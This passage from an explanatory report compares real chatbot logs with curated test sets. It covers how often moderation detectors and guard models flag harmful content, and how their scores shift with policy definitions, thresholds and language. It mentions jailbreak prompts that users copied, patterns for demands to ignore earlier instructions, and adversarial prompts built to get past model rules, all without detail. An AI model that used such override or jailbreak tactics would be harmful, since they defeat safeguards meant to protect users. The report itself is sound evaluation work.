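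Users' choices about which conversations to share could both keep harmful content out of published logs and bring it in. Yan and colleagues think that people mostly share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, which would keep harmful requests out. According to the description of sharetrawl, people also share what is funny or outrageous. A user who asked for erotica has little reason to publish it, but one who got a chatbot to write something appalling may be eager to. If this were common, the published logs would contain more harmful replies than harmful requests. OpenAI's API does flag slightly more chatbot turns than user turns in ShareChat (3.2% against 2.9%), but it does the same in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where nobody chose which conversations to publish.

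### Length, language and tasks

Curated instruction sets contain example requests and answers for training chatbots. A language model generated Alpaca's prompts, experts wrote Dolly's, and crowdworkers wrote Open Assistant's. The table compares them with three of the logs.

| Dataset | Tokens per user message (mean) | Turns per conversation (mean) | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 20 | 1.0 | 100% |
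| Open Assistant | 33 | 2.3 | 56% |
| Dolly | 110 | 1.0 | 100% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 2.0 | 78% |
| ShareChat | 135 | 4.6 | 62% |
| WildChat | 296 | 2.5 | 53% |

Curated messages can be longer than real ones, as Dolly's average is above that of LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's average is high partly because of a small number of very long prompts, and its standard deviation is about 1,600 tokens. The dataset has also changed over time, and a later, larger release that Yan and colleagues include in their comparison averages 1,993 tokens per user message and 1.6 turns per conversation.

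Most conversations are shorter than the average. The median in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat is a single turn, and only 3.7% of WildChat's conversations go beyond ten turns. ShareChat's median is two turns, perhaps because people are more likely to publish productive conversations. Single-turn test sets therefore match much of real traffic in length, although the 41% of WildChat's conversations with more than one turn contain most of its messages.

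Real messages are less tidy than curated ones in ways these numbers don't capture. WildChat's developers found that users often leave out what they want, switch languages in the middle of a request, and change the subject without warning. One person asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, and in the next message asked for PHP code to split expenses. Someone writing a test case about depression probably wouldn't include that second request.

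About 47% of the turns in WildChat are not in English. Chinese accounts for 13% and Russian for 12%. Open Assistant has nearly as much non-English text, but the largest share of it is Spanish. Japanese is the second most common language in ShareChat, with 18% of conversations. Detectors don't cover all these languages equally well. Yan and colleagues kept only 73% of ShareChat's conversations for their Detoxify analysis because the model didn't support the languages of the rest. A result on ToxicChat, which is more than 99% English, is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on the non-English turns in WildChat.

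The mix of tasks differs just as much. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 61.9% of the English ones opened with a request for creative or assisted writing. Analysis and explanation came next at 13.6%, and factual questions made up 6.3%. In OpenAI's data, writing made up about a third of ChatGPT requests shortly after WildChat's collection ended (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). It has since fallen to about a fifth, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%. In ShareChat, information seeking is the largest category, averaging 39.6% across the five platforms, and writing makes up only about 11% of its ChatGPT requests.

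These figures come from different classification schemes, so small differences between them mean little, but writing requests are far more common in WildChat than they were in ordinary ChatGPT use, even in 2024. This matters for detection because requests for stories and requests for advice raise different problems. Someone who asks for a violent scene may only want fiction. A question about medicine doses can be dangerous even if it contains no offensive words.

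The user population has also changed. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported in September 2025 that use had spread beyond early adopters and that most conversations were about everyday tasks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that has become more global and diverse. LMSYS-Chat-1M and most of WildChat date from 2023, when a larger share of users were trying out a new technology.

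### One detector, seven datasets

The next table shows the percentage of turns in each dataset that OpenAI's moderation API flagged. ShareGPT is a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations.

| Dataset | User turns flagged (%) | Chatbot turns flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Alpaca | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ShareGPT | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Open Assistant | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ShareChat | 2.9 | 3.2 |
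| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08 | 4.12 |
| WildChat | 6.05 | 5.18 |

Dolly and Alpaca contain almost nothing that the API flags, as expected of data for training a helpful assistant. Datasets for training and testing detectors, such as Llama Guard's, contain much more harmful text because detectors need many examples of it. Real traffic falls between the two, much closer to Dolly and Alpaca.

Knowing that people wrote messages for their own purposes isn't enough to predict how much harm a dataset contains. ShareGPT's conversations are real, but the API flagged a smaller share of their user turns than of those in Open Assistant, which crowdworkers wrote. ShareGPT and ShareChat both consist of published conversations, but ShareChat's rate is 18 times as high.

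Several differences in the table are less exact than they look. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 4%. Zeng and colleagues counted the API's labels for all 1.5 million English user turns in that dataset and got 3.65%. OpenAI also replaced the model behind its API in September 2024, after WildChat's figures came out and before ShareChat's collection period ended. The new model therefore probably affected the gap between ShareChat and WildChat.

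The rates for chatbot turns also depend on the chatbot's version. In April and May 2023, a larger share of chatbot turns than user turns was flagged in WildChat. The chatbot share then fell sharply, which the WildChat paper attributes mainly to OpenAI's model update on 27 June.

A more basic problem is that the share of turns a detector flags is not the prevalence of harm. The two are related by

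share flagged = prevalence × recall / precision

and equal each other only when the detector's misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. On ToxicChat, where 7.1% of the prompts were toxic, the API's recall was so low that it flagged only about 1% of all prompts. Anybody who had used its flags to estimate toxicity on the Vicuna demo would have been wrong by a factor of seven. The API may do better on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which contain a lot of explicit sexual material, but its flagged shares are still better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much harm any one of them contains.

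### Different detectors on the same messages

WildChat's developers also ran Detoxify on their data, with a low threshold of 0.1. It flagged 8.12% of user turns, compared with 6.05% for OpenAI's API. At least one detector flagged 10.46% of turns, but both flagged only 3.73%, or about 36% of all flagged turns. The detectors agreed on 93% of all turns, but they would agree on most turns by chance because each flags so few. Their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

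The developers read some of the turns that only one of the two detectors had flagged and judged most of them toxic, but they don't report how many they read. If their judgments and the shared flags were correct, at least 7% of user turns were toxic, not counting any that both detectors missed. A single detector's figure would then be too low, mainly because each detector misses much of what the other flags.

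The choice of detector can change whether users or chatbots appear to produce more toxic text. In ShareChat, Detoxify flags 4.1% of user turns and 1.6% of chatbot turns, while OpenAI's API flags 2.9% and 3.2%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the detectors are calibrated differently for user and chatbot writing styles. Detoxify reacts strongly to swearing, which users do more than chatbots. OpenAI's API has categories for sexual and violent content, which a chatbot can write in polite language.

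Zeng and colleagues compared detectors that were meant to find different things. They wrote a list of patterns for hostility and pressure directed at the chatbot, such as second-person insults and demands to ignore earlier instructions, and compared its matches with the API's flags for harassment and hate. Only 10.2% of the turns that matched the list also had one of those flags. To find out why, they used a language model to judge 223 turns that the API had flagged and the list had not. The model judged that 8.1% of these turns contained hostility towards the chatbot. Most of the others asked the chatbot to produce something hateful, such as a racist joke.

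The list also raised false alarms, with only about 40% of its matches genuine. Profanity was the main source of these errors, and only 11.5% of its matches were correct. After correcting for errors in both detectors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of user turns mistreated the chatbot, although the two detectors together had flagged 3.00%. The estimate includes pressure such as jailbreaks, so plain insults are rarer still. In ConvAbuse, by contrast, nearly all the abuse was aimed at the chatbots, which could not have written a racist joke on request.

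Most of the corrections to this estimate account for false alarms, but the researchers also found four turns that should have counted among 29 that neither detector had flagged. That sample is too small to support a miss rate, but it shows that the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.90%.

sharetrawl includes results from four detectors. Its makers score each message separately, whether it comes from a user or a chatbot.

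| Detector | Rule for flagging | Messages flagged (%) | Share of all messages scored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Score of at least 0.5 | 1.69 | 79.9 |
| OpenAI moderation API | Its own flag | 2.79 | 57.4 |
| Two language models in sequence | Their own flag | 2.98 | 98.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Score of at least 0.9 | 4.80 | 79.9 |

Detoxify and Llama Guard scored the same number of messages, nearly two million, but their rates differ almost threefold. Detoxify's threshold is five times the one that WildChat and ShareChat used, so its 1.69% rate cannot be compared with their figures. OpenAI's rate may change as the API scores more of the dataset, because it is scoring in file order and some platforms appear earlier than others.

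Differences in policy can produce much larger gaps than this. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compares three detectors on the same annotated therapy conversations. OpenAI's API flagged 2%, Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Under that policy, suggestions that are a proper part of a therapist's job count as unsafe. Without those flags, Llama Guard's rate would be around 3%, close to the others.

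### Turns and conversations

Some studies report the share of turns that a detector flags, and others report the share of conversations. The share of conversations is usually higher because one flagged turn flags the whole conversation. In ShareChat, OpenAI's API flags 2.9% of user turns, but 6.8% of conversations contain a flagged user turn, and 9.4% contain a flagged turn from either the user or the chatbot.

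The conversion between per-turn and per-conversation rates depends on how long conversations are and on whether flagged turns cluster together. ShareChat has about 19,000 flagged user turns in about 9,700 conversations, an average of about two per flagged conversation. If each flagged conversation contained only one, the same 19,000 turns would affect almost twice as many conversations.

The table shows how this affects comparisons between platforms. The first three columns of figures come from ShareChat and OpenAI's API. The last comes from sharetrawl, which used language models to score each conversation as a whole for harm.

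| Platform | Turns per conversation (mean) | User turns flagged (%) | Conversations with a flagged user turn (%) | sharetrawl conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 4.13 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 7.31 |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 3.49 |
| Grok | 3.69 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 10.37 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.28 |

ChatGPT's flag rate is about twice Perplexity's per user turn and more than four times Perplexity's per conversation. The gap is wider per conversation mostly because people hold longer conversations with ChatGPT. A longer conversation has more chances to contain a flag, so length alone could raise a service's rate per conversation. Grok has the highest rate per turn, but ChatGPT and Gemini both have higher rates per conversation.

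The overall rate in the sharetrawl column, 6.15%, is close to ShareChat's 6.8%, but it follows a different rule. Language models judged users and chatbots together, under a policy that includes misinformation. A check of conversations that the cheaper first model had rejected found few that it should have flagged. The rates for the other four services range from 4.05% for Manus to 9.20% for Kimi, and some are based on only about a thousand conversations.

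sharetrawl's total also depends heavily on which services its makers could find links for. Grok supplies a third of the conversations and 55% of the flagged ones. If the dataset had the same mix of platforms as ShareChat, with only 10% from Grok, the rates for each platform would give a total of about 4.5% instead of 6.15%. A trend in the total from one weekly release to the next could therefore come from changes in link collection, without any change in how people use chatbots.

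### Kinds of harm

Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's API flagged in WildChat. Another breakdown in the same paper puts it at 5.93% of all turns, which would be nearly everything the API flagged. The exact share is therefore unclear, but sexual content makes up most of the flagged turns either way. Harassment and violence each account for less than 1% of all turns. The predominance of sexual content fits a free, anonymous service that people used mainly for writing, and several of the jailbreak prompts its users copied most often asked for erotica.

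LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar but less extreme mix. In its English conversations, the API flagged 2.58% of user turns as sexual and 1.10% as harassment or hate. Repetition inflates these counts, since 37% of the turns flagged by either the API or Zeng and colleagues' list were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn. Open Assistant, whose prompts were written by crowdworkers for a shared project, shows almost the reverse pattern, with 0.46% of turns flagged for harassment and only 0.02% for sexual content.

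An overall score on WildChat would therefore mostly measure how well a detector recognises sexual requests. A detector could miss every request for help with violence or self-harm and still score almost as well. Operators who care about these rarer harms need separate results for each category. Even a million conversations may contain few examples of them, as OpenAI's API flagged self-harm in only 0.05% of WildChat's turns.

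Misinformation is by far the largest category in sharetrawl, covering 84% of the flagged conversations, while sexual content appears in 13%. A conversation can belong to several categories. Part of the contrast with WildChat may come from what people choose to publish, but OpenAI's API has no category for misinformation, so it could not have flagged any in WildChat, however common it was.

### Prevalence on a commercial service

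Large companies can measure their own traffic without depending on volunteers or shared links. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three mental health concerns.

| Concern | Users in a given week (%) | Messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Suicide | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.03 |

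The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The choice of unit matters here too, since the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the percentages into numbers of people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

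To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what such conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and ran a detection system on ChatGPT's traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. The conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot, and the company accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. It does not give the system's precision or recall, so readers can't tell whether the true figures are higher or lower.

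OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 conversations for each concern, selected because they are likely to draw out bad answers. On the suicide and self-harm set, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time. The company warns that error rates on these tests do not represent those in average traffic. It uses both kinds of data because a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five that concern suicide, far too few to measure how well a model responds.

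OpenAI's moderation API flagged 0.05% of WildChat's turns for self-harm, which matches OpenAI's figure for messages. The match may be a coincidence, because the API's category covers self-harm more broadly, including requests for instructions. If the two figures did measure the same thing, WildChat's anonymity would seem to have attracted people who wanted erotica without attracting more people in distress.

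## Do current detectors still score lower on real queries than on written test sets?

Guard models tend to score higher on test sets whose prompts researchers wrote, generated or selected than on the real queries in ToxicChat. But much of the difference comes from what the sets contain and where their makers drew the line between harmful and harmless, so the gap is weaker evidence about the effect of real users' wording than it seems. Researchers usually build test sets this way, and most published scores for guard models come from them, because some harms are rare in real traffic. At the rate at which OpenAI's API flagged self-harm in WildChat, researchers would have to label about 200,000 random turns to collect 100 examples.

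### Five common test sets

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests assembled to test whether automated attacks could get a language model to comply. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, point out that it has no harmless prompts. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe as unambiguous.

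Nvidia's Aegis and Llama Guard's training set both take prompts from conversations that Anthropic collected for research on harmlessness. People typed these prompts to a chatbot at researchers' request, so they aren't real traffic. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that Aegis labels as criminal planning, from somebody who wants to live rent-free in an abandoned ski lodge without anyone noticing.

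WildGuardTest, from the developers of the guard model WildGuard, has 1,725 prompts, both harmful and harmless. Of these, 796 are adversarial, meaning they are worded to disguise the request or get round a model's rules. Ilin and colleagues class the dataset as synthetic.

Only the OpenAI Moderation set, with 1,680 messages, comes from real use. According to Ilin and colleagues, OpenAI collected it partly by hand and partly through active learning, in which a model selects the messages most useful to label. The share of harmful messages therefore doesn't reflect real traffic, although the wording is real. The accuracy and F1 figures that Zheng and colleagues report for several detectors are consistent only if 30% to 37% of the messages are harmful. In ToxicChat, which began as a random sample, the share is 7%.

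Written and selected sets can cover harms that a random sample would almost never contain. For *TRACE*, researchers sampled harmful prompts from S-Eval, a curated benchmark, drawing separately from each of nine risk categories in English and Chinese. A curated set can also target one type of mistake. XSTest, for example, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to catch detectors that react to alarming words.

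Combining real and curated prompts can also make scores hard to interpret. TRACE takes all its harmful prompts from S-Eval and its harmless ones from WildChat, so a detector could score well by recognising the style of benchmark prompts. PolyGuard had the highest F1 of 18 guard models on these prompts, 91.2%, but it is unclear how much of that score comes from the difference in style.

### Scores on prompts

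*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of guard models on all five sets and on ToxicChat. The table gives F1 scores on prompts, in percent, for some of these models. Roblox Guard comes from the gaming platform Roblox, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Qwen3Guard appears twice because its "controversial" label can count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose).

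| Detector | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.2 | 73.9 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| WildGuard | 70.7 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 100.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 78.6 | 72.2 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.5 | 68.4 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
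| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.7 | 81.2 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 98.5 | 97.4 |

Most of these detectors still score lower on ToxicChat than on the written test sets, but all of them do far better on ToxicChat than the detectors Lin and colleagues tested in 2023, when the best off-the-shelf F1 was 34.6%. Llama Guard 4 has the widest gap, scoring 46 points lower on ToxicChat than on HarmBench. The OpenAI Moderation set is also hard for most of the detectors, and Roblox Guard and GuardReasoner do worse on it than on ToxicChat.

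Not every detector scores lower on real queries. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives ShieldGemma-27B, one of Google's guard models, an F1 of 72.9% on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, but only 57.3% on HarmBench and 54.3% on WildGuardTest. Zheng and colleagues note that the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma was trained to detect only four categories (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), which could explain a weakness on benchmarks that cover many more.

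A published average can hide these differences. Llama Guard 4's average F1 on prompts is 82.5% in Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison, which leaves out ToxicChat, and 75.9% in the Qwen report, which includes it as one of seven sets. The average is lower still in Liu and colleagues' paper, at 65.5%, because they weight each set by its size and 41% of their prompts come from ToxicChat. The model's scores on the individual sets barely differ between the three papers.

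### When every prompt is harmful

On HarmBench, a detector can't raise a false alarm, because there is nothing harmless to flag. Precision is always 1, and F1 depends on recall (R) alone:

F1 = 2 × 1 × R / (1 + R) = 2R / (1 + R)

This makes weak results look better than they are. Roblox Guard's F1 of 80.2% on HarmBench corresponds to a recall of 67%, or 160 of the 239 prompts. Llama Guard 4's 97.6% corresponds to a recall of 95%, or 228 prompts. The SimpleSafetyTests scores seem to be calculated the same way, because each one equals the F1 a detector would get by catching a whole number of the 100 prompts with no false alarms.

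A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on both sets but about 23% on ToxicChat, because only about 13% of the 2,853 ToxicChat prompts that Liu and colleagues used are toxic. Those prompts are apparently the human-labelled part of the test half. AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, doesn't help either. Every version of Ilin and colleagues' detector, good or bad, has an AUPRC of 1.0 on HarmBench, because any ranking is perfect when all the items are harmful.

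Results for an earlier model, Llama Guard 3, allow an estimate of how much of the gap is due to this. On HarmBench, its F1 of 98.9% means that it caught 98% of the prompts. On ToxicChat, Zheng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.2% and an F1 of 47.5%. If they used the whole test half, where 7.1% of prompts are toxic, those two figures imply a recall of about 50% and a precision of about 46%.

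Without any false alarms, a recall of 50% would give an F1 of about 66%. Missed prompts therefore account for about 32 of the 51 points between the two scores, and false alarms for the other 19. HarmBench makes Llama Guard 3 look better than it should, but the model also failed to flag half the prompts that ToxicChat's annotators considered toxic.

### Training on the test's own source

GuardReasoner's score on ToxicChat doesn't show how it would handle queries from an unfamiliar service because, according to Liu and colleagues, its training data includes ToxicChat's training half. They built their own model from GuardReasoner and trained it on the same data, so that model's 81.2% on ToxicChat has the same limitation. Curated sets have this problem too. WildGuard's developers trained it on the companion set to WildGuardTest, and GuardReasoner's training data includes both that set and Aegis's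 training set.

However, training on data from the same source as the test set can't explain the whole gap. GuardReasoner was trained on examples from ToxicChat, Aegis and WildGuardTest, but still scores 10 to 12 points lower on ToxicChat than on the other two. WildGuard scores 19 points lower on ToxicChat than on Aegis, and neither set comes from WildGuard's own dataset.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much such training helps. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, a list of harm categories and told it to reason before answering. Without further training, it scored 66.8% on ToxicChat, higher than WildGuard (63.1%) and Llama Guard 3 (47.5%) in the same test. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples from six datasets, including ToxicChat, by rewarding correct labels, which raised its score to 72.8%.

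The six-point gain is much smaller than the 2023 gap between roberta-base models trained on ToxicChat and those trained on outside data. A modern language model can probably recognise many indirect requests without labelled examples, so it has less to learn from the training half.

### One model under two definitions

Qwen3Guard labels borderline prompts "controversial." Counting these as safe instead of unsafe raises its F1 on ToxicChat from 68.5% to 82.7% but lowers its F1 on Aegis from 91.6% to 76.2%, even though the model's labels stay the same.

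Qwen3Guard scores 23 points higher on Aegis than on ToxicChat under the strict definition, but about 6 points higher on ToxicChat under the loose one. The gap between ToxicChat and WildGuardTest also shrinks from 21 points under the strict definition to 4 under the loose one. A researcher who tested only one definition could conclude either that real queries are much harder than curated ones or that there is hardly any difference.

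Scores on the OpenAI Moderation set rise from 68.4% to 81.2%, and those on ToxicChat also rise. The Qwen report attributes this to more permissive labelling in both sets. These are also the two sets of real messages, so low scores on them could come from the permissive labels or from the messages being real. The rarity of harmful prompts also contributes to low scores, because flagging borderline prompts produces more false alarms when most prompts are harmless.

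Qwen3Guard's developers suggest that test sets draw the line in different places because their makers handle risky prompts differently. Some take a "trust-but-verify" approach and let borderline prompts through, assuming the chatbot will answer them safely. Others want to stop risky prompts before they reach the chatbot. The developers found much less inconsistency between datasets that label chatbot replies, since a reply contains the content that policies are meant to prevent, while annotators have to guess what a prompt might lead to.

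The developers also trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model without the borderline label, leaving it with a single fixed boundary. It scored 71.1% on ToxicChat and 86.1% on Aegis. A matching model with the label scored higher on both, reaching 80.9% on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9% on Aegis in strict mode.

The Qwen3Guard report gives its 8-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts, but this headline figure uses whichever of the two modes scored better on each dataset. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. An operator would need to label a sample of a service's traffic to know which mode suits it.

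### Errors and disagreements in the labels

Some low scores come from doubtful labels. In *CourtGuard*, one language model argues that a chatbot's reply is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides, all with reference to written policies. Its developers used it to look for mistakes in existing benchmarks. One dataset had labelled a chatbot's explanation of how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs as safe. The developers considered this an error because the policy they used forbids presenting false information as fact.

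The advice is bad, but the label is a mistake only if the dataset's own policy covers misinformation. If an audit uses a different policy, its count of "wrong" labels includes both labeling errors and differences in definition.

ToxicChat's annotators also disagreed with each other, which limits the score a detector can reasonably reach. If the agreement rate in their trial holds for a typical pair of annotators, scoring one annotator's labels against the other's would give an F1 of about 73%. The final labels should be more consistent, because the group discussed disagreements. Even so, a detector that scores around 80% may already agree with the labels about as well as another careful person would, and further gains might come from learning this group's labeling habits.

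Removing training examples that were probably mislabelled improved one small detector's cut-off between harmful and harmless prompts, but not its ranking of them. Ilin and colleagues trained the detector, removed the examples it kept getting wrong, and retrained it. Its F1 on ToxicChat rose from 49.2% to 58.9%, while its AUPRC, which measures how well it ranks prompts, fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.434.

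A later experiment in the same paper, which added 10,000 difficult synthetic examples to the detector's training data, had the opposite result. AUPRC on ToxicChat rose from 0.737 to 0.783, while F1 dropped from 68.6% to 57.2%. Choosing between the two versions by F1 alone would therefore have favored the one that ranked prompts worse. The version trained on the synthetic examples still had a much higher AUPRC on WildGuardTest (0.914) than on ToxicChat, partly because WildGuardTest has a larger share of harmful prompts.

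### Detectors that read the policy

If definitions cause so much of the gap, a detector that reads the policy along with the message might close it. CourtGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both work this way. Zheng and colleagues tested the idea most directly. With its usual list of 18 harm categories, their detector had an F1 of 77.2% on WildGuardTest, which was not in its training data. When they gave it WildGuardTest's own categories instead, its F1 rose to 82.3%. The gain was about five points on both plain and adversarial prompts.

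That is a useful improvement for a change that needs no retraining, but it is only about a third of what Qwen3Guard gained on ToxicChat by moving its boundary. A list of categories defines which subjects count, but it doesn't settle whether a mildly suggestive request is sexual content, or whether asking how a poison works is asking for help with a murder. Qwen3Guard's two settings differ in how they treat cases like these.

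The CourtGuard paper tested gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model reached an F1 of 90% on replies to jailbreaks that people had labelled under the MLCommons policy, 82% on samples from HarmBench, and 32% on samples from ToxicChat. The 90% shows that the model can apply a written policy well when the labels follow the same policy.

The 32% is weak evidence about real queries because the detectors judged chatbots' replies, while ToxicChat's labels describe users' prompts. The sample was also small, at 270 conversations, and every detector in the comparison did badly on it, with the best F1 at 58%.

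Giving ToxicChat's policy to such a detector would be difficult in any case, because nobody wrote it down in full. A chat service, however, can write a policy that includes its decisions on borderline cases. CourtGuard's developers tested the approach on a task far from chat safety, replacing the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. On 100 edits, CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were each right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b. A difference of four edits is too small to establish much of an advantage.

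More policy text can also help. CourtGuard's accuracy on JailJudge, a benchmark of jailbreak conversations, rose from 84.0% to 88.7% when its developers added OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons policy.

Roblox Guard, designed to adapt to different sets of harm categories, comes closest to closing the gap in Liu and colleagues' table, with scores of 79.9% on ToxicChat and 80.2% on HarmBench. The scores are close partly because Roblox Guard misses a third of the prompts in HarmBench, which contains only harmful ones. Its ToxicChat score is good by current standards, but an operator worried about severe harms would still have reason to hesitate before using it.

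### Accuracy outside English

Nearly half of WildChat's turns are not in English, and some detectors that do well in English fail in other languages. The Qwen report compares several detectors on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The table gives their F1 scores in percent.

| Detector | English | Russian | Japanese | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
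| WildGuard | 93.9 | 63.9 | 53.1 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard | 95.4 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8 | 68.0 | 53.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

NemoGuard, from Nvidia, is the best of these in English but nearly useless in Arabic, where PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard in strict mode perform much better. Qwen3Guard's training data covers more than a dozen languages, partly through machine translation. Llama Guard 3's scores are similar across languages, but low even in English.

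Qwen3Guard's loose mode, which suited ToxicChat, does badly here. Switching from strict to loose mode lowers the score by 17 points in English, 37 in Japanese and 45 in Arabic, so Qwen3Guard must be using its borderline label more often for harmful prompts in Japanese and Arabic than in English. An operator who chose loose mode after testing it on English traffic would unintentionally apply a more permissive policy to Arabic speakers.

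The Qwen3Guard Technical Report also tests detectors on ToxicChat machine-translated into Chinese. From English to Chinese, NemoGuard's F1 fell from 75.6% to 51.0%, while PolyGuard's fell from 71.5% to 69.7% and Qwen3Guard's, in loose mode, from 82.8% to 78.7%. Translation isolates the effect of language because the requests stay the same, but it doesn't measure how detectors handle what Chinese speakers type themselves, with their own slang and copied jailbreaks.

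A poor score in another language can also reflect a difference in policy. On Qwen's in-house Chinese set of politically sensitive prompts, no outside guard model scored above 48.3%, while Qwen3Guard reached 88.6% in strict mode. Political sensitivity is a category in Qwen's own policy, and not all the other developers had trained their models to detect it. Because 862 of the 1,412 prompts are harmful, flagging every prompt would have scored about 76%, above Qwen3Guard's 72.3% in loose mode.

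Results on TRACE are more encouraging, with 17 of 18 guard models scoring higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, but the comparison may not be fair. TRACE samples 1% of the prompts in each group, and WildChat has about four times as many English turns as Chinese ones. The Chinese part of TRACE therefore probably contains fewer harmless prompts for each harmful one, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

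### Synthetic queries that are hard to catch

Curated prompts can also be harder than the ones people write. For *NodeSyn* (2026), Rashid, Yang and colleagues at Google generated queries about self-harm and medical advice. They used a model they had trained on experts' examples to break each subject into a detailed tree of topics. They then linked the topics to published research and to the groups likely to ask about them, and had a language model write queries in the voices of people from those groups.

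The researchers tested three unnamed guard models on these queries, as well as on human-written queries and generic synthetic ones. The table shows the percentage of queries that each model passed as safe.

| Subject | Guard model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A | 29.6 | 35.6 | 73.0 |
| Self-harm | B | 13.7 | 11.3 | 56.4 |
| Self-harm | C | 40.3 | 2.0 | 47.1 |
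| Medical advice | A | 67.1 | 1.7 | 78.8 |
| Medical advice | B | 60.3 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| Medical advice | C | 32.2 | 29.2 | 50.2 |

Every guard model let through more of the NodeSyn queries than of the human-written or generic synthetic ones. On self-harm, model B let through four times as many NodeSyn queries as human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues found that the generic queries were less nuanced and less often implicit than the others. This fits their method, which for self-harm was to give a language model only the policy definition and ask for a query to test a safety filter. Synthetic data can therefore be the easiest or the hardest part of a test, depending on how it is made.

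The percentages probably overstate how many harmful queries the guard models missed. Rashid and colleagues checked that the queries were relevant to the subject, but a relevant query isn't necessarily harmful. Some of the self-harm queries are written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals, and a guard model may be right to allow a nurse's question about the severity of an injury. Standard guard models also have no category for ordinary medical advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so the high percentages in the medical advice rows are unsurprising.

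The human-written self-harm queries are also an imperfect comparison. They come from a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums. If they are forum posts, their writers may have described their feelings much more openly than someone asking a chatbot for information would.

The chatbots' answers are better evidence that at least some of the NodeSyn queries were risky. Across four chatbots, an automatic rater judged 16.5% of the answers to the NodeSyn self-harm queries harmful or risky, and each chatbot did worse on these queries than on the human-written ones. One chatbot's rate rose from 1.9% on the human-written queries to 9.9% on the NodeSyn queries. People who checked 700 of the automatic ratings found errors in 8.6%, so the lowest rates are very uncertain. Since more than 80% of the answers were rated safe, a guard model that blocked every NodeSyn query would have stopped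 many conversations that the chatbots handled well.

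## Why does a detector raise more false alarms on live traffic than in tests?

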